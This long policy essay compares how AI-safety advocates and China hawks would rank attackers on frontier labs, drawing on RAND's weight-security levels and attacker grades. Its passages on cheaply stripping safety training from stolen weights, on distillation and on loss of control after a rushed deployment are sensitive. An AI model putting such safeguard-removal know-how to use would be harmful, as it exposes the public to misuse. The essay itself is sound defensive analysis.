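# Which attackers frontier AI security should prioritise: safety goals and national-competition goals compared

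## What is being protected, and how are attackers and defences graded?

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable AI models, and of the knowledge used to make them, against theft and tampering. Companies do most of this work, but lawmakers have begun to scrutinise it. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for details of their defences and for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Khanna warned that the theft of an advanced model's weights by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that their theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in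 AI (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).

The worry about humanity goes with a safety goal, which is to keep dangerous AI capabilities from anyone of any nationality who would misuse them or lose control of them. The worry about the American lead goes with a competition goal, which is to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. People who support AI security chiefly for that second reason are the China hawks in this debate. Many people hold both goals, evidently including Khanna. But a company has a limited number of security engineers, and which attackers it should stop first depends on its threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which harms would follow. The two goals may lead to rather different threat models.

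### Weights, insights and integrity

For practical purposes a trained model is its weights: a very large file of numbers, fixed during training, that determine how the model responds to any input. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, treats the weights as the thing most worth guarding, and much of its argument is about cost. A frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, takes enormous amounts of computing power and data to train, and the weights are the product of all that spending. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model, for someone who already has the weights, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price GPT-4's reported training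 bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures, but only a very large revision would close the gap.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. It can do none of this when someone runs a copy of the weights on their own machines. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training). Nevo and colleagues think a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

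Nobody can recall a stolen copy either. According to the same paper, at least one of the leading models of its day, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024, and securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. After most other kinds of data theft, a company can change its passwords and carry on, but a leaked model stays as capable as it was when it leaked.

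Stealing a model's weights still does not make the thief the developer's equal. The thief needs chips to run the model, and the developer's next model will overtake it. To keep pace, the thief would have to steal again or learn how the developer does it. That knowledge is the second asset: algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights study, reports that across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A given amount of computing power therefore went about 2.8 times as far each year. According to the report, stealing such methods could save an adversary years of work, and some methods might also lower the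 barriers to dangerous capabilities.

Insights are harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a copy in transit is easier to notice, and a company can confine them to a few closely monitored servers. An insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of somebody's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain one, and the people they consulted rated the human routes, such as careless talk at conferences, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Weights therefore come first partly because they are valuable and partly because they are easier to guard. The case for this priority looks strongest if the main worry is what a thief could soon do with the current model. It is weaker if the concern is which country will be ahead in three years, because a lasting lead also depends on insights.

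An integrity attack secretly alters a model or its training data, rather than stealing the weights, so that the model later behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Nevo and colleagues call protecting integrity important but do not cover it, and they leave training-data poisoning off their list of attacks because it does little to help anyone steal weights. A developer with a high grade on RAND's scale has therefore shown that its weights are hard to steal. This is weaker evidence that they are hard to tamper with, although some of the same controls, such as giving fewer people access and keeping better logs, presumably help with both.

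In a distillation campaign, a rival queries a model on a massive scale and trains its own model on the answers. This is a borderline case because the rival doesn't copy any weights, but Nevo and colleagues count it as an attack because their subject includes mimicry as well as theft. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of distillation by Chinese companies, while few cases are known in which a malicious actor took the weights themselves.

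### Five grades of attacker

Most arguments about AI security borrow RAND's vocabulary, and RAND's numbers come largely from interviews. RAND (2024) counts 32 experts in its method chapter and 31 in its conclusion. The 32 include six government specialists in information security and two people who work on insider threats. Another 14, nearly half of the group, were senior staff of frontier AI companies. From these interviews and the published record, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. They included most routes because there was evidence that someone had used them successfully in the real world. They included a few others because the majority view was that the attack was new but likely, or because several experts reported cases that had never become public.

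*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access behind them. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Grade | Comparable to | Time and budget | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, and no existing tools or access | Several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
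| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person with their own attack tools | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer means but real access | Several months, up to $1 million (for the outside group) | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
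| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several trades, with state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | A year, up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, and access built up over decades | Years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | SL5 |

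The grades apply to individual operations rather than to countries. Nevo and colleagues estimate that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but conducts only a handful at OC5. A Chinese attempt on an American laboratory could be either, depending on how much Beijing chose to spend on it, so the goal of stopping China does not correspond to a single security level. Likewise, a very good hacker who uses a stock attack against the whole internet counts as OC1, the lowest grade.

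The gaps between grades are also uneven. From OC3 to OC4 the budget ceiling rises tenfold, and from OC4 to OC5 a hundredfold.

The researchers scored how feasible each of the 38 routes was for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means better than 80 percent. They then used the scores to guide the design of the security levels. Defences against a route start at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on it. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest grades and 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Armed break-in first reaches 2 at OC4, so defences against it start at SL4. A military takeover of the site scores above 1 only for OC5. The researchers treated this rule as a starting point and adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts.

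Attack routes that only states can use account for a fair part of the difference between SL4 and SL5 and the lower levels. Nevo and colleagues count eight routes that score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, though nine rows of their table seem to fit. These routes include planting a job candidate inside the company and reading secrets from the signals that hardware leaks.

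Each score is a rounded summary of expert opinion about one step of an attack on an average technology company with only basic defences, roughly SL1. A crime syndicate's score of 4 for bribery therefore means an estimated 60 to 80 percent chance of completing that step, not of stealing GPT-4. The scores also describe a single operation, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the chance that one of them works. Ten independent attempts with a 20 percent chance each would succeed at least once about 89 percent of the time. Real attempts on one company are not independent, since a defender who notices the first will be readier for the second, but repeated attempts can still make up for some lack of skill. RAND's scale ranks attackers only by capability, so other sources are needed to judge how many attackers there are, how badly they want the weights and what they would do after stealing them.

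### Five levels of defence

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, then describes a benchmark, which is a set of concrete measures that the experts thought would roughly achieve that level. It describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of them. It defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that someone could plausibly claim thwarts most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, in part because some of the equipment did not exist.

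Both scales are cumulative. Each grade of attacker has all the capacities of the grades below it, and each benchmark from SL2 upwards requires every control from the lower levels. A company at SL3 may be helpless against a routine state operation, but one that reaches SL4 to keep out foreign intelligence services has, on paper, also protected itself against crime syndicates, industrial spies and its own disgruntled staff. A national-competition hawk who secures defences against Chinese intelligence would therefore also give safety advocates protection against criminals.

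The researchers, however, describe the single scale as a simplification, with thresholds drawn along a continuum, and they warn that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A laboratory that hardens its software enough to hinder a state but leaves a second, badly protected copy of the weights on another server is not at SL4, however much it has spent. The levels are cumulative only for companies that finish the lower ones before, or alongside, the higher ones.

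RAND also places insiders in OC3, the same grade as crime syndicates, terrorists and industrial spies. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a developer's systems, which may now mean an AI agent as well as an employee. The insiders in RAND's 2024 definition are people, such as a senior researcher with a grievance. Such a person has almost none of a crime syndicate's money, tools or hacking skill, and does not need them because they already have access. RAND says it groups these attackers together because a robust defence against any of them takes a comparable level of investment. The measures themselves overlap only in part, so the SL3 benchmark combines what each attacker would require, including a programme to detect insider threats. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

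Each feasibility score reflects whichever member of the grade is best at the attack in question. The table's OC3 scores therefore combine the syndicate's hackers with the employee's access, and an actual OC3 attacker will usually be weaker on some routes than the scores suggest. A company could also reasonably worry about only one of these two attackers, and would then want some of the SL3 measures well before the others. RAND allows for this by inviting readers to adapt their defences where the attacker they fear differs from the category.

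### Where the experts disagreed

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, which is mostly good current practice applied everywhere without gaps. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting it a little stricter and some a little looser. They disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, including top-priority state operations, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, most of the spending above SL3 is wasted because SL3 is already enough. If the second group is right, most of the spending on SL5 is wasted because it wouldn't significantly hinder OC5 operations.

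Experts disagreed most over measures that would slow the company down. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people are authorised to access them, for instance a number in the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They were similarly divided over limits on how fast data may leave the systems that hold the weights. One side considered these limits an excellent safeguard that would barely affect legitimate use, and the other considered them useless and ruinous. The experts generally agreed, however, that insider risk was a concern and deserved serious effort.

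Claims about what it takes to reach SL2 or SL3 are better supported than claims about SL5, whether the goal is safety or national competition. Opinions differed much more about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about OC1 to OC3, and many of the national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They infer that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate states, and that their own scores may be too low. That inference is fair, but it relies on the word of people who cannot show what they have seen, so outsiders have no good way to check the more alarming estimates of state capability.

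The state grades also assume that the attacker is a foreign government working in secret. RAND cautions that a developer's weights will be much harder to secure if its own country's intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations.

RAND does not say which level any company should reach, and its benchmarks are neither a standard nor a compliance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also make no such recommendation for insights, for which they propose five separate levels, added on top of the protection for weights. Their framework describes what an organisation would need to do if it wanted to protect a certain insight against a certain grade of attacker. A company may choose a different level for each asset. They give the example of one that defends its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second because it thinks adversaries are more likely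 to target the weights.

Nevo and colleagues list some considerations that should determine the security level for model weights: what the model can do, whether its capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. Whether the last consideration justifies a lower level depends on the goal. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, protecting this one achieves little for either goal. But if the comparable model is held securely in a Chinese laboratory, China gains little by stealing the American one, and a hawk might accept a lower level for it. A safety advocate would have no reason to agree, because a criminal group that stole the American model would still gain all its capabilities.

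## Which attackers do safety advocates put first, and why?

Safety advocates have reasons to worry about that criminal group that would hold even if China had no AI industry at all. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Some AI models can help people cause mass harm, or soon will.
2. The harm does not depend on the thief's nationality.
3. A stolen copy has no effective safeguards.
4. If the weights become public, everyone who might misuse them gets them at once.

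Anyone who accepts all four has to count everyone who could steal or leak the weights, including ransomware gangs, terrorists, an employee who publishes a model on principle, and one who leaves a copy on an unprotected server. They must also count thefts from any company whose model is dangerous enough, whether the company ranks first or sixth in the world, and whether it is American or Chinese.

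### What the premises claim

Safety advocates mostly fear biological attacks and hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group with an AI system that explained how to design a pathogen, obtain the materials and spread the result might do far worse, partly because a pathogen, unlike sarin, replicates. In the paper's hacking example, someone who took over enough digital thermostats could switch them on and off every few minutes, and the power surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace.

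The second premise is nearly self-evident, since hacked thermostats that burn out a transformer do the same damage whoever hacked them. But it covers only the damage from a given misuse, and the chance of that misuse varies greatly between thieves. For example, a doomsday cult might want a pandemic, while the Chinese government would have much to lose from one. Safety advocates disagree largely because they judge these chances differently.

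There is good evidence for the third premise. Jeffrey Ladish's *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) describes how his organisation, Palisade Research, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Newer models have more layers of protection, but some of those layers are outside the weights. A company can loosen them without changing the weights, and so can anyone who steals the weights. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, and differs only in the limits on its answers and the list of permitted customers. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz's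 *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic also sells one underlying model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards on Mythos.

The fourth premise depends on an unstated assumption that attackers gain more than defenders when everyone has the model. People who favour publishing weights often believe the opposite. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that technology which favours defenders should spread widely, and they think well-maintained software such as the Chrome browser can cope with AI-assisted hackers. But they doubt that defenders can keep up with attackers in biology or critical infrastructure. A cure takes much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and power and water systems often run for years on software that is hard to update. Their view seems right for at least the next few years, though it means the case against a leak depends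 on what the particular model is good at.

### Why every developer counts

If the worry is that anyone at all might get a dangerous model, the least careful developer matters as much as the leading one. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies hold equally dangerous models and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 41 percent. Perfect security at one company lowers this only to 34 percent, whereas halving the risk at all five lowers it to 23 percent. The same pattern holds whenever several companies have similar models and weaknesses. Ladish similarly argues that more companies mean more points of failure, and that some would stay relatively weak even if a government ordered all of them to reach the top security level. He takes this as a reason to concentrate the most dangerous work in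 fewer places.

The same reasoning applies to Chinese laboratories, although American safety advocates can do less about them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that Washington should urge Beijing to safeguard its AI chips, because neither government gains if terrorists get them. The closest precedent they offer is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet collapse. Their argument seems to apply at least as well to model weights, since a thief can copy weights but has to physically remove chips.

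Developers sometimes publish a model's weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement against releasing any model that matches an expert virologist. Protecting five companies' weights perfectly would achieve little if a sixth company put an equally dangerous model online for free.

### Terrorists and leakers before superpowers

The clearest argument for guarding against terrorists and leakers before Chinese spies comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They are not purely safety advocates, since a third of their strategy concerns American competitiveness.

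"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that superpowers will deter each other. If a state seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, it would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and at worst with missiles. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Such threats may not restrain "rogue actors", the paper's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states, so the only reliable course is to keep the capability out of their hands.

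Hendrycks and colleagues recommend information security that can stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders, but they explicitly do not try to stop the most capable states. This is roughly security level 3 (SL3). They say that going further could take years of extreme focus and would damage the companies. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, so removing them would drive a lot of talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. Rivals might also see a fortified laboratory as a bid for monopoly and attack it early. Hendrycks and colleagues include the theft of weights on their escalation ladder, below open sabotage. They call theft by a rival superpower concerning, but think the public release of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat.

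Safety advocates base their worry about insiders more on people's stated opinions than on incidents. They cite Rich Sutton, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook and has said that people should not resist AI's "succession", and an investor who called AI gloriously uncontrollable. Neither man has threatened to leak a model, but it is reasonable to think that a few of several thousand employees might hold such views strongly enough to act on them.

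North Korea is a problem for this position. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from states like it, and they mention the billions it has stolen through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. But its hackers are more capable than a terrorist group's. RAND cites allegations that the regime spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, presumably each year. Security designed to stop terrorists and disgruntled employees might well fail against North Korean hackers, and stopping them would require at least some of the measures in SL4.

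A second difficulty is that a stolen copy is only as safe as the servers where it ends up. If Chinese intelligence took an American model and stored it carelessly, terrorists would have another place to steal it from. So even someone who cared only about rogue actors would have some reason to stop superpowers from stealing models.

### State theft as a safety problem

Other safety advocates fear theft by states most, but for safety reasons rather than because they want America to win. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) argues that theft puts more competitive pressure on developers and allows less careful people to build or run artificial general intelligence, which is AI with roughly the range of a human mind. Ladish and Heim think that mishandling such a system could end in human extinction.

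Theft creates this pressure by erasing the victim's lead. A laboratory that is a year ahead of its rivals has time to spend six months testing a dangerous new model before using it. If a rival steals the model in the first week and starts using it immediately, the remaining months of testing can look like time spent falling behind. The theft makes the world less safe even before the rival misuses the model, because it gives the victim a reason to stop testing. This only happens once the victim knows about or suspects the theft, which might not be until the rival's own products reveal it.

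Ladish adds that an actor willing to steal a model is unlikely to handle it with great care. Many safety plans depend on restraint. A developer might, for example, have near-human AI systems work on making AI safe instead of building a stronger successor. A thief under pressure may well build the successor. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the American government's readiness for AI threats, includes a scenario like this, in which a state steals a powerful model, deploys it before adequate safeguards exist and causes a widespread loss of control.

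The selection effect is plausible but weaker than it sounds, because a country's willingness to spy is weak evidence of how careful the engineers running the stolen model would be. Most major powers steal secrets, including some that might handle AI cautiously. The argument about lost time seems stronger, because it holds even if the thief is no more reckless than the victim. It would also apply to theft by an ally or another American company, which helps distinguish this position from a China hawk's.

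Hendrycks and colleagues describe nearly the same pressure. They worry that officials who feared falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system. But they disagree with Ladish about deterrence. If threats of sabotage hold both superpowers back, a stolen model is a survivable setback. If they don't, the theft shortens a race that both sides think could be fatal. Nobody yet knows whether such threats would restrain a government that believed it was months from a decisive breakthrough, so it seems unwise to leave the weights poorly protected on the assumption that they would.

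Ladish concludes that the leading companies need SL5, because the most capable states will make them top-priority targets. Such "state-proof" security might mean only an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation fails to get the weights within two years. Even that may be impossible for weights that a company uses every day. If so, safety advocates who fear states most would do better to spend the money on limiting the damage after a theft, or to argue against building the model.

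The two groups disagree less in practice than in theory. Ladish and Heim consider ordinary cybercriminals difficult but not extraordinarily difficult to keep out, and state hackers extremely difficult. A company working towards SL5 has to reach SL3 first, so the two groups could agree on most of what it should do this year and still disagree about whether it should go further.

### Could a criminal group run a stolen model?

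Stealing a model's weights would be pointless for a gang that could not run them. RAND calls misuse of stolen weights "eminently feasible", and a rough calculation suggests that the hardware, at least, is affordable. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thieves would need at least 25 to hold the model, and a few more for working memory. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 25 cost $75 an hour, or about $54,000 for a month of continuous use. An amateur with $1,000 could afford roughly 13 hours. A crime syndicate with the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for attackers of that class could easily pay for a month, and even a model five times the size would cost it only about $270,000 a month. The thieves could also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though the model would perform somewhat worse.

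They would need to rent the chips without attracting attention, or buy them from a dealer who didn't ask what they were for. This is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Tracking would add a second barrier behind the laboratory's defences, though as few as 25 chips could be hard to find.

Skill is probably the bigger obstacle. Many engineers can run a large published model, but it usually comes with its architecture and working software. Hackers who copied only the weights would have to work out the rest, and a ransomware gang may have nobody who can. Insiders are more worrying in this respect. An employee who stole the weights would have much less trouble, since RAND notes that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

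Stealing a model may be easier than using it. Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who seem to have been mostly teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the login details of 71,000 Nvidia employees. According to Ladish, they got in by tricking people, without advanced hacking tools. They didn't need to understand chip design to steal Nvidia's secrets, and a similar group could presumably steal a model without knowing how to use it.

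### How much would the model help them?

A gang that got the model running would most likely want money. GPT-6 Astra would suit that aim well, because OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest grade on its scale, and only High, one grade lower, for biological and chemical risks. More ransomware and theft would be bad, and an attack on a hospital network or a power company could easily do more harm than the gang intended. But most criminals don't want to kill thousands of people, because there is no profit in it. The catastrophic cases require attackers willing to kill on that scale, such as Aum Shinrikyo, and such groups are rare.

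The evidence on biology is mixed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A laboratory trial the same year was more reassuring. *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, an analysis of transcripts from that trial by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, found that the models frequently gave the novices incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on experience was not the only thing that held the novices back (summarised in Homeland Security News Wire, 2026). However, the trial used models from 2025, and today's are considerably stronger.

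OpenAI's figures for GPT-Rosalind-6 are more useful for thinking about theft, because the company tried to estimate how much its safety training might lower the model's scores. The model answered 78.3 percent of questions correctly on the test of hazardous knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 85.0 percent, above its 80 percent threshold for indicating High capability. The adjusted score is close to a worst case, since a model without safeguards would presumably get some of the refused questions wrong. Infobae reports that the model passed the High threshold in three of four biological tests with this adjustment, though OpenAI cautions that the tests do not fully measure the ability to cause biological harm.

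Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 to expert teams working on harmless stand-ins for weapons research. Of 16 participants on a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions supported by an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to that threshold.

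These results suggest that current models save experts a lot of time but help less when users cannot spot the models' mistakes. A gang of hackers with no biologist would probably gain little from a model's knowledge of biology, while a trained biologist with bad intentions might gain a good deal, and such people may already be trying. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). That wording does not establish what the scientists intended. Anthropic could block them only because they were using its own service.

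Attackers may also come to need less skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, to measure how much of the work it could do on its own. A model that could run experiments as well as explain them would be much more useful to a thief with no laboratory experience.

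### Sellers and publishers

Thieves who cannot use a stolen model can still pass it on to someone who can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this point about algorithmic insights, which a thief without chips or engineers might sell to somebody who has both. It applies at least as much to weights, which the buyer could use without further research. The buyer might be a terrorist group, but a government could pay more. A company that defended itself only against foreign intelligence services' usual methods could still lose its model to those services if they bought it from a criminal gang.

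A seller has a reason to keep the model file secret, because nobody will pay much for something available free. Each sale therefore gives the model to only a few more people, while publishing it makes it available to everyone. Attackers may publish for financial reasons as well as idealistic ones. Extortionists who steal data commonly threaten to release it unless the victim pays, and they sometimes have to carry out the threat if they want the next victim to believe them. A gang with no interest in biology could therefore put a dangerous model on the internet because a victim didn't pay the ransom.

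The best reply to doubts about what criminals could do with stolen weights is that the weights could become public. Once they are, it no longer matters whether the thieves can run the model. Other people will reconstruct the architecture, shrink the file, remove the refusals and write instructions for everyone else, most of them for innocent reasons. The model would still give bad advice about laboratory work, and a novice might not notice. But a biologist who could tell the good advice from the bad could use the model without stealing it or asking a company that might be monitoring its use.

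It is much harder to say who would first do serious harm. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, told the *Hindustan Times* in *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) that nobody knows which actor will first try to exploit AI's abilities in biology. This uncertainty gives safety advocates a reason to start with the defences that stop the most kinds of thief, and to be wary of any plan that protects against only one.

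## Which attackers do China hawks put first, and why?

China hawks worry about a narrower group of thieves who could use a stolen model to overtake the United States, which only China seems able to do. The hawks believe that AI will decide economic and military power, that the United States is ahead, and that China could catch up more cheaply by stealing than by doing the research. Chinese intelligence services also have the skill to steal from AI companies and a long record of stealing from others. Hawks therefore want American companies to plan their security around the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, rather than ransomware gangs.

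Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the laboratories' security was too weak to stop North Korea, let alone the Chinese ministry at full strength. Arnold (2025) compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, and wants the government to protect the riskiest models accordingly. Mahmood (2026) gave Congress the most detailed list of Chinese methods in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda.

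### How much is the lead worth?

Arnold fears that China would gain a strategic monopoly on global power if it developed artificial general intelligence first. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months' lead on superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one more quickly, so that a small head start soon becomes a large one. If progress stays gradual, and armies and factories take years to make use of each new model, a lead of a few months would matter much less. Mahmood's case depends less on an intelligence explosion, because he also expects China to use stolen models for surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons.

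Mahmood puts China about seven months behind the United States in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a late-2026 podcast transcript, puts it six and a half months behind, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. So if China stole the best American model today, it would get roughly what it could expect to build itself in half a year. To stay level by theft alone, it would have to steal a model about twice a year.

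Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing an ordinary model such as GPT-4, without the recipe behind it, would not do much for China. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. One theft might then be enough for China to catch up, because the stolen model could help build its successor, and he says any American lead would vanish.

That seems too strong while the hardware gap lasts. Automated AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so a country with a sixteenth of the computing power would get much less out of the same model. But Aschenbrenner thinks China might eventually build more data centres than the United States, and then the gap would offer no protection. He also wants a lead of a year or two for safety reasons, which is similar to Ladish's argument about lost time. This helps explain why both safety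 advocates and hawks cite him.

### Would theft be cheaper than research?

Theft looks cheap compared with training a model. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a companion to his testimony, cites an estimate that single large training runs cost as much as $400 million in 2024. RAND's budget ceiling for a standard state operation is $10 million, so ten failed operations at that ceiling would cost a quarter as much as a $400 million run. A top-priority operation, at up to $1 billion, could cost more than the training run. But money may not be China's main constraint. It also lacks chips, and theft lets it use a model it might not have had the chips to train.

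Aschenbrenner thinks that, for now, stealing methods would help China even more than stealing weights. He estimates that better methods let the same computing power do about three times as much each year, which is close to the figure in RAND's study of algorithmic insights. He says American export controls perhaps triple what computing power costs Chinese laboratories, but American laboratories leak methods worth just as much. He thinks that if American laboratories kept their methods secret, their advantage could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

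At the rate of progress Aschenbrenner estimates, an advantage that large would take two to four years to build. The present gap of six and a half months would be worth a factor of about 1.9, even if better methods accounted for all of it. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets have leaked. He predicted in 2024 that the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, and it is hard to tell whether he was right, because a stolen idea looks much like one developed independently.

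China must have good methods, or it couldn't stay so close to the US with so few chips. It developed some itself; 80,000 Hours, for example, credits DeepSeek with a revolutionary ability to get more out of fewer chips. Others come from published research, hiring, and distillation campaigns. Mahmood argues that Chinese models trail American ones by such a steady interval that copying is a better explanation than independent invention. The steady interval is decent evidence that Chinese companies follow American ones, but weak evidence of how they do it, because a company can learn a lot just from seeing a competitor prove that something works.

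Other witnesses at Mahmood's hearing put more weight on different routes, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, said leading AI researchers consistently told him that distillation and access to American chips were the two reasons for China's rapid progress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also emphasised computing power. Mahmood replied that model weights were extremely important too, and that the United States could not protect them if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them.

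All three could be right, since Alperovitch was explaining how China had progressed and Mahmood was warning about what it might do next. They might still have different spending priorities. Someone who agreed with Alperovitch would probably fund efforts to catch chip smugglers and fake customer accounts before funding stronger protection for the weights.

### Means, record and denials

The evidence that China steals technology is strong. In the testimony *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), a Georgetown University researcher who studies AI and hacking, traces the record back more than twenty years. It includes the Titan Rain attacks on the American government and its defence contractors, the theft of intellectual property from technology companies in 2009, and the later theft of government personnel files. In 2015 there was some hope that China would stop hacking for commercial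 gain, but Lohn now hears less optimism.

Mahmood also cites Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a federal jury convicted in 2021. Xu spent about five years collecting aviation secrets from American and French companies, both by recruiting insiders and by coordinating attempts to hack the companies. Mahmood expects the same combination at AI companies, and in his testimony he calls compromised insiders and cyber intrusion the most serious routes for theft. Each makes the other easier; for example, an insider can tell hackers where to look and help hide what they did.

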